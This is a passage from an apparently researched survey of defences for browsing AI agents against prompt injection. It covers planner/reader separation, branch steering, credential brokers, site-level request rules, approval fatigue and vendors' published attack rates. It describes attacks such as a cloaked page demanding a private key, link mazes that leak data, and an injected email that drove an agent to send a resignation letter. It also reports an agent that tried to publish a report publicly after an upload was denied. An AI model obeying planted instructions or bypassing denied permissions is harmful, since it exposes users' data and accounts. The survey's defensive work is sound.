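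*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the model can do but still lets it read the page. The model writes each action as code, and a compiler rejects the action before any of it runs if the code uses a tool or data outside its permissions. With a capable model, the system solved 76 per cent of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent. But a poisoned page can still influence everything the model does within those permissions.

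### When agents pass work to each other

Products increasingly use a main agent that delegates parts of a task to specialised ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. They asked a group of three CaMeL-protected agents to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database.

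The database agent and the main agent handled the instruction as data, so their programs didn't change. But the main agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, wrote a program that included the planted instruction, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers propose sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate to zero, compared with 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 12.9 per cent without CaMeL. The gap looks minor on this benchmark alone, but an attacker who knew about it would target it.

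### The documentation page, with a planner and a reader

Zychlinski recommended this kind of separation as a defence against the cloaked documentation page that demanded a private key. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to connect a program to a weather service and gives the address of the service's documentation. Under CaMeL, the planner might write a program with four steps:

1. Fetch the page at the address the user gave.
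2. Have the reader extract the service's request address, its parameters and an example.
3. Have the reader write a function from those details.
4. Save the function in a new file.

The site recognises the agent and sends the page that demands the key. The reader may treat the demand as legitimate, but it can't run a command or look up an environment variable. The attack fails because the planner wrote the program before the fetch, and no step in it does either of those things. The key never enters the process, so a later check has nothing to catch. The user may not get a working function, though, since the site withholds the real documentation until it has the key.

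If the user also asks the agent to test the function with the real key, the program needs a step that reads the key and sends it to the weather service. The cloaked page can supply a request address on the attacker's server. With only a planner and a reader, the agent would send the key there. CaMeL's interpreter tracks that the address came from the page, and its policy allows only the weather service to receive the key, so the policy check stops the request. This works only if the policy identifies the real service independently of the page. If a user approves the address because it looks plausible, the attacker gets the key.

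The page can do damage even if the attacker never gets the key. If the page gives a wrong parameter, the function will fail. Its example code might switch off a security check or rely on a software package that the attacker controls, and the reader model could copy either into the function. The interpreter can refuse to run code derived from an untrusted page, but its labels don't protect a user who later runs the file.

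### Planning clicks on an unseen page

The documentation task suits CaMeL because the same steps work whatever the page contains. But on most websites, the next click depends on what appeared after the last one. A planner that can't see the page has no information about whether the train is sold out, whether the site requires a postcode first, or where the button is.

AgentDojo contains few tasks in which the right actions depend on the data. Costa and colleagues put about 20 of its 97 tasks in this category, and Li and colleagues count only six that require the agent to change its plan partway through. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how these designs would cope with ordinary browsing.

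Policies are also harder to apply to clicks than to tool calls. Software can check the recipient field in a call to an email tool, but the screen coordinates of a click don't show whether it will open a harmless tab or confirm a bank transfer.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it predicts. As the plan runs, the reader describes the screen, and a separate model call checks whether a predicted condition holds, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then follows the yes or no branch. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of a plan consists of fallbacks that never run.

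The researchers tested this version, CaMeL-NOVA, on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs. They chose 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected. With CaMeL-NOVA, it completed 31 of them at the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Reaching the second figure in practice would require a way to pick out the successful attempt, and repeated attempts are of little use when each one might have real effects, such as buying a ticket.

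Planning one step at a time, as FIDES does, gave similar results but used about 30 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because the planner had to reread the history at every step. CaMeL-NOVA used about twice as many.

### Steering the agent between permitted branches

A plan with branches gives the page some influence over the agent, because the interpreter chooses a branch based on what the reader model reports. In branch steering, an attacker manipulates the page so that the agent takes a harmful path that the plan already allows.

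Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this attack with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Their plans routinely dealt with such notices, so the model that reads the page found the false one and the agent clicked on it, which led to the attacker's website. The page contained no instructions to the agent, and every action was in the plan. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, but versions of the attack defeated both checks. Their attacker controlled only part of the page, but the operator of a cloaking site controls all of it and can tailor every screen to the branches that a planner is likely to write.

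A fixed plan offers almost no protection against branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 tasks, ranging from bank transfers to changes in medical doses. In tests with the same 74 attack set-ups, the attacks succeeded 67 times against an ordinary agent and 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA, which follows a fixed plan.

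Their own system, COBRA, adds limits to each branch before the agent reads any page. The limits cover which sites the branch may contact and, where the system has an approved description of a site, which operations it may perform there and with what values. Software checks the computer's outgoing requests, since these show what a click actually does. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs.

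The planner that writes those limits can get them wrong. When the researchers checked 30 sets by hand, 28 were right, one blocked a permitted operation and one allowed a forbidden one. A limit also can't cover a value that never appears in a request. If a shop's checkout request contains only the product's number, COBRA can't reliably detect that the page showed a false price.

COBRA is meant to ask the user for an important value when only an untrusted page can supply it, and it did so in 20 of 22 such cases. In a follow-up test on 11 tasks, the agent completed 10 when simulated users supplied the value and none when they told it to use the record on file instead.

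The restrictions also reduce the share of harmless tasks the agent completes. COBRA completed 38.8 per cent of 361 desktop tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 as both planner and reader and up to five attempts per task. An ordinary agent with the same model completed 51.0 per cent.

### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the central guarantee, control-flow integrity, to mean that every tool call belongs to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Data from a page may select one of the plan's branches but can't add a new one. CaMeL's policies add control over data flow, meaning which values may go into which tool calls.

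| What a poisoned page attempts | Result under CaMeL with suitable policies |
|---|---|
| Adding an action to the plan | Impossible |
| Sending a secret to someone who may not read it | The policy check stops it |
| Changing the recipient of a planned message | The check stops it if the policy requires a trusted recipient |
| Choosing between the plan's branches | Possible |
| Putting a false claim into the answer | Possible |
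| Persuading the user to do something harmful | Possible |

The guarantee holds no matter how cleverly the attacker words the page, as long as the interpreter has no exploitable faults, the labels are correct and the user hasn't pasted an attacker's text into the request.

An agent can also leak information through its choice of actions. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent direct flows of secret data, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Paul used a maze of links to get the user's details out of Claude through such a channel. A policy can close this channel by treating each visit to a link as a consequential action, but then the agent can't follow links it finds on untrusted pages, which is much of what browsing involves.

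None of these checks establishes whether a page is true. The reader would summarise the shop's false comparison of electric bicycles, the interpreter would pass the summary to the user, and no policy would block it.

### "Follow the instructions on this page"

Many web pages contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before paying. Each of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party and requires the agent to revise its plan. Without a defence, three commercial models completed 52 to 60 per cent of the tasks. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but no model completed any task.

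The zero shows that CaMeL's design fails completely on a common kind of task, but it doesn't measure how much CaMeL would lose in everyday use, because the researchers chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle. More flexible systems do better. DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve departures from it, completed 30 to 37 per cent of tasks with the same commercial models, while 1 to 3 per cent of attacks succeeded. Hempel and colleagues report that KAIROS completed 51.7 per cent with GPT-4o, close to the undefended agent's 53.3 per cent, but under attack it completed 37.1 per cent, against 55.5 per cent for the undefended agent.

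The conflict is sharpest when the user asks the agent to do whatever a page or document says. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks have this form, and FIDES blocks them by design, because the agent can no longer make a trusted payment after reading the document. A more permissive system has to decide which of the document's instructions the user meant to authorise, and the request doesn't specify them. The adaptive attacks that got past KAIROS targeted tasks of this kind, and its reviewing model treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

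For a short page, such as an installation guide, the model that reads could turn the instructions into a list of steps for the user to approve before the agent acts. This would also help against cloaking, because a user who checked the list against the guide would probably notice a step that had been sent only to the agent. But most users would approve a long list without checking it.

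## Keeping accounts and secrets out of a deceived agent's reach

If a page deceives an agent, the damage depends on what the agent can reach, such as files, passwords, accounts and ways to send data out. An operator can put many of these out of reach before the agent starts browsing.

Much of an agent's reach comes from ambient authority, the power it has merely because it runs in a session where the user is already logged in. When a user logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a code that the browser attaches to every later request. The site then treats those requests as the user's own, even if an agent made them.

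*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Operator, an OpenAI browsing agent, that exploited the agent's access to the user's accounts. The user asked the agent to investigate a problem report on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can post them. The attacker had written the report, which instructed the agent to get the user's private email address from Hacker News, a forum where the user was logged in, and send it to the attacker's site. The attacker didn't need a password because the browser already had a valid session.

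### Three ingredients and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

Browsing supplies two of the three ingredients, because every page from the open web is untrusted content and every request can carry data out in its address. Willison adds that loading an image or showing the user a link to click can also carry data out. Private data is therefore usually the easiest ingredient to remove.

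Theft isn't the only danger, since an agent can delete a user's files without sending anything anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

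If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta gives an example of dropping each property.

| What the agent gives up | Example | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | A coding agent inside a company | It reads only data from trusted authors |
| Private data and sensitive systems | A web research assistant | Its browser starts with no session data |
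| Free action and communication | A travel assistant | A person confirms each booking, and the agent can't open addresses it has made up |

An agent can also browse the open web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems in the same session. The connection has to stay off for the rest of the session, because the text of the web pages stays in the model's context.

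Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". An agent with those two properties can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's second property, access to private data, also covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta still changed "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but leaves each operator to decide which systems matter.

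*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) shows that a team of agents can also break the rule even when each agent follows it, because text passes between them. Suppose a research agent without logins reads a poisoned page and sends its notes to a second agent that has access to the user's email. The second agent now has all three properties, even though it never opened the page. To check a team, an operator has to trace which agents untrusted text and private data can reach, then look for any agent that is exposed to both and can also change something. A team can stay within the rule if its agents pass on only fixed fields, such as a date or a price, instead of free text.

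### A separate machine

A container is an isolated environment in which a program can use only the files, settings and connections the operator has provided. If Zychlinski's coding agent had run in a container without the private key, it could not have disclosed the key to the cloaked documentation page. A separate computer without the key gives the same protection.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls such isolation safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

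A container keeps an attacker away from the user's hard disk, but it does not protect a logged-in email account. The messages are on the email provider's servers, and the browser inside the container holds the session cookie that gives access to them. If a page persuades the agent to forward a message, the request leaves the container as ordinary web traffic, and the provider accepts it as the user's.

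### A browser with no logins

The operator can keep a deceived agent out of the user's accounts by giving it a browser profile with no saved logins. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode" for this purpose. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommended using it whenever a task doesn't require acting in the user's accounts, and keeping logged-in browsing for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison praised the logged-out mode but thought it unfair to make ordinary users judge when logging in is safe.

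If a task needs one account, the operator can log the agent in to that account alone, but the login may also give it access to other sites. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, point out that a site may accept a login from a separate identity service, and that related sites can share session cookies. Their system uses labels for trust and secrecy to control a browser agent. It doesn't track which sessions are open, and instead assumes that the user may be logged in on any site they have listed as trusted.

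An agent can also get private information without a website login, from the user's request or, as in Paul's attack on Claude, from the assistant's memory of past conversations. Meta therefore recommends giving a research agent little private information beyond the request and telling the user how their data might be shared.

A login-free profile doesn't prevent false answers, because an agent can repeat the shop's misleading bicycle comparison even when no one is logged in. Meta lists misinformation among the harms that its rule doesn't prevent.

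The profile also rules out tasks such as checking an order, changing a booking or replying to a message. It is unclear how many everyday requests this affects. Meng and colleagues note that most earlier tests of browsing agents use read-only tasks without an active login, so a login-free agent would do nearly as well on them. But WebBench, a collection of realistic web tasks, includes many that require an account, such as placing orders and changing settings. How much usefulness the agent loses therefore depends heavily on whether people use it mainly for research or for errands.

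### Passwords the model never reads

When a task needs a login, a credential broker can enter the password without exposing it to the model. Zverev and colleagues built a similar mechanism into SPIDES. The model receives a placeholder instead of the password and chooses the form field where it should go. The software then inserts the real password and records which site may receive it. Once untrusted text has influenced the agent, the agent can't send the password to any other site unless the user approves.

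Hiding documents also avoided some refusals, because the provider's safety filters sometimes blocked Claude Opus 5.5 when a task came with a visible file containing login details. The model completed more tasks with the files hidden than it did with no defense.

A broker keeps the password from the agent, but it doesn't protect the account. Once the broker has logged the agent in, the session cookie lets the agent act as the user, so a deceived agent could empty a mailbox without learning its password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise notes that a valid credential may give access to a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised there.

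### Limits on which sites the agent can use

An operator can restrict the agent to the sites a task needs and allow it to read some sites without acting on them. Chrome, for instance, separates read-only from read-write access for its agent.

The restriction has to apply to requests, because an agent can reach the same page in many ways. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

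Restricting an agent by site can also be both too loose and too strict. Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard, a defence that asks for approval when the agent moves data from one site to another. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted text. Between 53 and 73 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, because an agent can do harm within a single site, for example by copying private account details into a public comment. Yet 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks in the test required moving data between sites, so banning such transfers would have blocked them.

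An agent's access can also be limited to certain parts of a page. *AC4A* (2026) describes software that covers the other parts with solid boxes before the agent sees the page. In a test with a game's website, an agent with permission to read could see the list of past games, but the delete buttons stayed covered. Someone first has to record which permission each part of the page requires.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which site owners state what agents may do on their site. Enforcement is deliberately left to others, so the file alone would not stop a deceived agent.

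### Addresses that carry data out

A requested address can carry data to the server, so Meta suggests that an agent with private data should open only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it constructed itself.

The sources need to be trusted because an attacker can prepare the addresses in advance, as Paul did with the maze of links that leaked a user's details. If a page offers 32 links, the agent's choice reveals five bits (2⁵ = 32), which is enough to identify one letter of the alphabet, so leaking a ten-letter surname takes ten clicks. Capping the number of links the agent follows would limit the leak, but would also stop it from reading a long manual.

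A list of permitted destinations can stop an agent from sending data to an unknown server. It is less useful against a cloaking site that the user asked the agent to visit. That site has to be on the list, so data is safe from it only if the agent never had the data.

### How ceLLMate checks requests

Meng and colleagues' ceLLMate combines limits on sites with rules for individual actions. It runs as a Chrome extension and works with any agent that uses the browser. Like COBRA, it checks outgoing requests instead of clicks, because a request usually has a clear purpose. For example, on GitLab, a site for managing code, one address receives a request only when someone adds a new access key to an account.

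Meng and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The site's developers publish an agent sitemap. It lists the requests that matter for security and gives each a name, such as "ViewCart" or "PlaceOrder".
2. The developers or a trusted third party write rules for the named actions. Each rule allows an action, forbids it or sets a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. A language model reads the user's request, but nothing from the web, and works out which sites the task requires. For each site, it then selects the smallest sufficient set of rules and fills in values such as the price limit.
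4. The user reviews the selection and can change it. The rules then stay fixed unless the user updates them.
5. The extension checks every outgoing request against the rules.

The model chooses the rules before the agent opens any page, so a poisoned page can't influence the choice. ceLLMate also grants no access unless the request names a site, as in "buy a coffee maker on Amazon" rather than just "buy a coffee maker."

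Some conditions depend on information that the request doesn't contain. In the researchers' sitemap for Amazon, the order request doesn't include the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page. The extension has to save the total because the page disappears before the browser sends the order.

### What the tests of ceLLMate covered

Meng and colleagues tested how well three models select rules, using 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-management sites. The models chose exactly the right rules for at least 94 per cent of the tasks in each category. They did less well on the 32 shopping tasks that also required them to fill in a value, getting everything right in 81 to 97 per cent of cases.

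In one error, the user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wish list, but the model selected a rule for adding it to the shopping cart. Other selections left out a necessary permission, which stops the task, or included an unnecessary one, which an attacker could exploit. The user can correct either kind of error before the agent starts. The researchers had rewritten vague tasks to include clear limits, so the models would probably make more mistakes with everyday requests.

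Meng and colleagues used WASP, a benchmark for prompt injection against browsing agents on GitLab and Reddit, to test whether ceLLMate blocks attacks. Even without ceLLMate, the benchmark's ready-made injections succeeded less than 17 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7 per cent against four other models, which was too rarely to test a defence properly. So they wrote 12 scripts, one for each of the attacker's goals on GitLab, that carried out the harmful actions directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent.

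The user's tasks were to comment on a problem report and to upvote one, so the rules allowed the agent only to read and write such reports. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, which included deleting projects and giving the attacker access to the code. The result shows that the extension can stop forbidden requests even when the agent is completely compromised. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent would finish under the rules. They also left out the Reddit attacks, in which the agent posts a harmful comment, because posting comments is part of the user's task.

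Zingrillo and colleagues measured how much the sitemaps contribute, using a modified version of ceLLMate inside their own system, COBRA. Of WASP's 21 attacks, 19 involved a request that a rule could forbid. Limiting only which sites the agent could contact stopped the five attacks that contacted another site, but none of the 14 that stayed on the same site. With sitemaps, COBRA stopped all 19. The other two attacks depended on the wording of text that the agent was allowed to post.

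The extension adds little delay. Eleven page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300, an increase of 7.25 to 15 per cent. An agent normally spends more time waiting for its model than loading pages, so users would hardly notice the delay.

### When the site writes its own description

The extension can apply rules to individual actions only on sites that have a sitemap. Meng and colleagues expect developers to write sitemaps to protect their users, and compare the work to documenting an API. They wrote a 51-entry sitemap for GitLab by hand. Zingrillo and colleagues are less sure that sites will cooperate, since some depend on advertising to human visitors or don't want agents to use their services.

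Other people could write the sitemaps instead. MESA, a crawler built by Zingrillo and colleagues, drafts them automatically. Its drafts included every action needed for 18 of 25 tasks on various websites and 18 of 26 on Reddit. Of the 18 tasks on various websites, the agent completed 11 under site limits alone and 10 of those 11 with the generated sitemaps. Someone would have to review the drafts and update them whenever a site changed.

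A cloaking site creates a different problem, because its owner controls both the description and the server. The owner could label a purchase "ViewCart". Even an accurate sitemap written by someone else can't guarantee what the server does after it receives a request. Zingrillo and colleagues found this limit when they tested COBRA against 1,223 attacks through poisoned tools. COBRA stopped 1,210, but in the other 13 the agent sent exactly the same request as in an honest case, and the server did something harmful with it.

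Meng and colleagues don't claim to solve this. They assume that attackers can post reviews or comments on a trusted site but don't run it. If the user sends the agent to an attacker's site, ceLLMate still blocks requests to unrelated sites, which would have stopped the theft of the email address from Hacker News. But ceLLMate may not stop the agent from giving the attacker's site private information the agent already has.

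ceLLMate also doesn't track what led the agent to make a request. Zverev and colleagues criticise it for this, because a poisoned page can still influence any action that the rules permit. CaMeL's data labels are designed to track that influence.

### Buying a lamp for no more than $50

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp on Amazon for no more than $50 in total. The selected rules allow the agent to browse products, change the cart and place one order within the limit. The sitemap covers all the shop's important requests. An attacker then hijacks the agent through a poisoned review, and the agent tries every action in the table.

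| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a lamp's product page | Passes | Browsing is allowed |
| Put a lamp in the cart | Passes | Changing the cart is allowed |
| Place an order for $64 | Blocked | The total is over the limit |
| Place an order for $49 | Passes | The total is within the limit |
| Place another order for $49 | Blocked | The user allowed one order |
| Add a delivery address | Blocked | No selected rule allows it |
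| Open the user's email | Blocked | The task doesn't need that site |
| Send the user's name to an unknown server | Blocked | The server isn't on the list |

The one-order limit is optional, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that without it the agent could keep placing $49 orders. The extension may also approve an outdated total if the agent raises the quantity and checks out before the page updates, so the researchers slow down rapid actions.

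The attacker can still waste the user's money. The review may lead the agent to buy a bad lamp, perhaps from the attacker's own listing, and every request involved is permitted. The direct loss is at most $50.

The limit is much weaker if the shop is deceptive. Suppose an unfamiliar shop recognises the agent, shows it a total of $49 and charges the user's saved card $190. The extension reads the total from a page that the shop wrote, so it allows the order. A spending limit set with the user's bank would still work, because the shop can't change it.

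### Approval, and how people give it

The remaining barrier is to ask for the user's approval before the agent makes a payment, sends a message or deletes something. This works only if people read the requests, and many stop reading them when there are too many, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But Anthropic also had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

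An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with that check. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

People did better with everyday decisions in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of these.

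| Unrequested action | Approved |
|---|---|
| Calling the airport to confirm a flight | 88% |
| Adding $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently deleting an old timesheet | 35% |
| Reading recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Reading private messages | 35% |
| Buying a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Posting publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

The descriptions were in plain language and there were only 18 prompts, which may explain why these participants caught more than Anthropic's testers, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. About a third of the participants still approved a purchase or a deletion that nobody had asked for. The unrequested actions came from the assistant itself, and some looked helpful.

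Another group in Yan's study set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer prompts than the group that approved actions individually (10.9 on average instead of 18), but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules and then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that came up. The comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one because Yan added extra participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment.

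Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the approval process contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that agents look for another way to complete a task when a user denies permission. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it. If a user refuses to let an agent send an email, the software therefore needs to block other ways of sending the same information.

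These findings weaken any defence that relies on a person for difficult cases. Zverev and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SPIDES, but they assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request. SPIDES showed an average of 1.84 approval prompts per completed task, so someone who delegates thirty tasks a day would see about 55. Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in twenty after fewer prompts than that.

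Operators should therefore ask users for approval only before actions that could do serious harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo the action, and giving stronger warnings when they can't. Where possible, the approval prompt should show the recipient and amount from the outgoing request, because the agent's explanation may repeat false information from a cloaked page. If the amount appears only on the page, the user should check it in their own browser before approving, since the shop may have shown the agent a different price.

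## How released products combine defences

Companies that release browsing agents combine several defences, because each one fails against some attacks. The products differ in how much they leave to the user. Google's Chrome browser applies nearly all of its protections automatically, while OpenAI's Atlas browser keeps its agent out of the user's accounts only if the user chooses a special mode.

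### Google Chrome

Chrome's agent, which runs on Google's Gemini models, clicks and types in the user's own browser, often on sites where the user is logged in. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google protects it. If a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, each step passes through several checks:

1. A classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the main model, the planner, is working. If it detects an attack, Chrome won't act on that content.
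2. The planner proposes an action. Google has trained it on known attacks and directs it to put the user's instructions ahead of the page's.
3. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered page text, so a page can't address it directly. If it rejects the action, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.
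4. If the action leads to a new site, a similar model decides whether the task requires that site. A fixed rule also restricts any address the planner writes to known public ones.
5. Chrome asks the user before it opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message.

All of these checks are on by default. The user can also watch a log of the agent's steps, pause the agent or take over. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) listed the same critic, site limits and approval requests for business customers, who can pay for additional rules on what data an agent may transfer.

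Google planned one list of sites that the agent could only read and another of sites where it could also act, but Parker says the first release tracked only the second list. Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them.

The critic is better at catching actions that don't fit the task than bad choices within it. It should reject an attempt to email the user's contacts during a shopping trip. But it may approve buying an overpriced T-shirt from a deceptive shop, because the purchase serves the stated goal and the critic has no access to the page that might reveal the problem.

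Parker gives no attack success rates for Chrome. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google measures these rates for its email and document assistants by attacking them with and without each defence, but doesn't publish the results.

### OpenAI's Atlas

OpenAI's Atlas browser has an agent mode that can act for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a new version of the agent's model, trained to resist attacks that an automated attacker had found (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated agent whose reasoning it can read, and revises the text several times before the real attempt. In one case, it planted an email containing an injection in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office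 reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter.

Atlas users get the retrained model automatically, and the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases and emails. Users themselves have to choose logged-out mode or limit the agent's logins to the sites a task needs. OpenAI also advises them to give narrow instructions, because a request to take "whatever action is needed" makes it easier for a planted instruction to influence the agent. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

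### Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity's Comet

Anthropic runs "prompt injection probes" in many of its products. They inspect the results of a tool call, such as a fetched page, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Claude Code, which can control a browser, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. This combination, called auto mode, is the default, so users who would rather approve actions themselves have to select a different mode.

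Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document on the model's safety tests, points out that the probes check inputs and the classifier checks outputs, so an attack has to get past both.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, also has a built-in agent. Perplexity uses a classifier to screen the pages the agent reads, and that classifier's flags supplied the BrowseSafe++ data. The other public evidence on Comet discussed here comes from outside tests.

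### Published success rates

The table shows three sets of results from 2026. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the first two tests for Anthropic, and OpenAI ran the third itself.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attacker | Defences active | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's benchmark | 1, 10 or 15 | Fixed texts from public competitions | Model and general misuse filters, no injection probes | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
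| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 200 per scenario | Software trained on the same scenarios against older Claude models | The same | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| | | | The same, plus injection probes | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injections | Average over all attempts | Adaptive software, whose attacks OpenAI had also used to train the model | Model | 0.05% of attempts |

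None of these rows shows results for a browser agent. Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Its 1,804 attacks had worked against several models, but they don't adapt to the model being tested.

Anthropic generated browser attacks by testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and replayed them against newer ones. The attacks still succeed against newer models that lack the additional safeguards. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The safeguards were probably on for that test. Even with that result, about 2 per cent of similar scenarios could be vulnerable, and an attacker who revised the attack texts against Opus 5 might find some of them.

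Anthropic reported in July 2026 that browser use was among the areas where Opus 5's resistance to injections had improved most. Claude Opus 5.5, its successor, did about as well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the model. The November system card for Fable 5.2 has newer results in its own section on prompt injection, according to the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

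OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's latest model. The 0.05 per cent figure covers what OpenAI calls direct prompt injections. Several of OpenAI's other tests use indirect injection, through developer tools and web pages, which is closer to what a browsing agent faces. The model gave the right response more than 97 per cent of the time on those tests, so it may have failed in up to 3 per cent of cases.

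Safeguards outside the model have also improved, according to older figures. When Anthropic released its Claude for Chrome extension with Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per test environment succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone. The original safeguards lowered that to 7.6 per cent, and the improved ones to 1.4 per cent.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

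The attack success rate a company publishes depends on the attacker as well as the model. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers on the same scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1. The human testers found a successful attack in 13 per cent of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84 per cent.

Results can change even when the model and the benchmark's name stay the same. According to The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark in July 2026. Anthropic's September figure was 4.8 per cent. In between, Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic stopped reporting some older models. Comparing Opus 5's September score with another model's July score would give the wrong impression of both models.

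The success of an attack also depends on the kind of task. The technology news site VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Fable 5.1 was later found vulnerable in 31 coding scenarios, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's models became less safe at coding, because the attacker and scenarios may also have changed.

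Companies also differ in what they publish. VentureBeat compared their documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent task and for repeated attempts, while OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on connected apps. Google published no injection benchmark in its Gemini model card or the accompanying safety report. Publishing more results can make Anthropic's products look worse, because there are more unfavourable numbers to quote.

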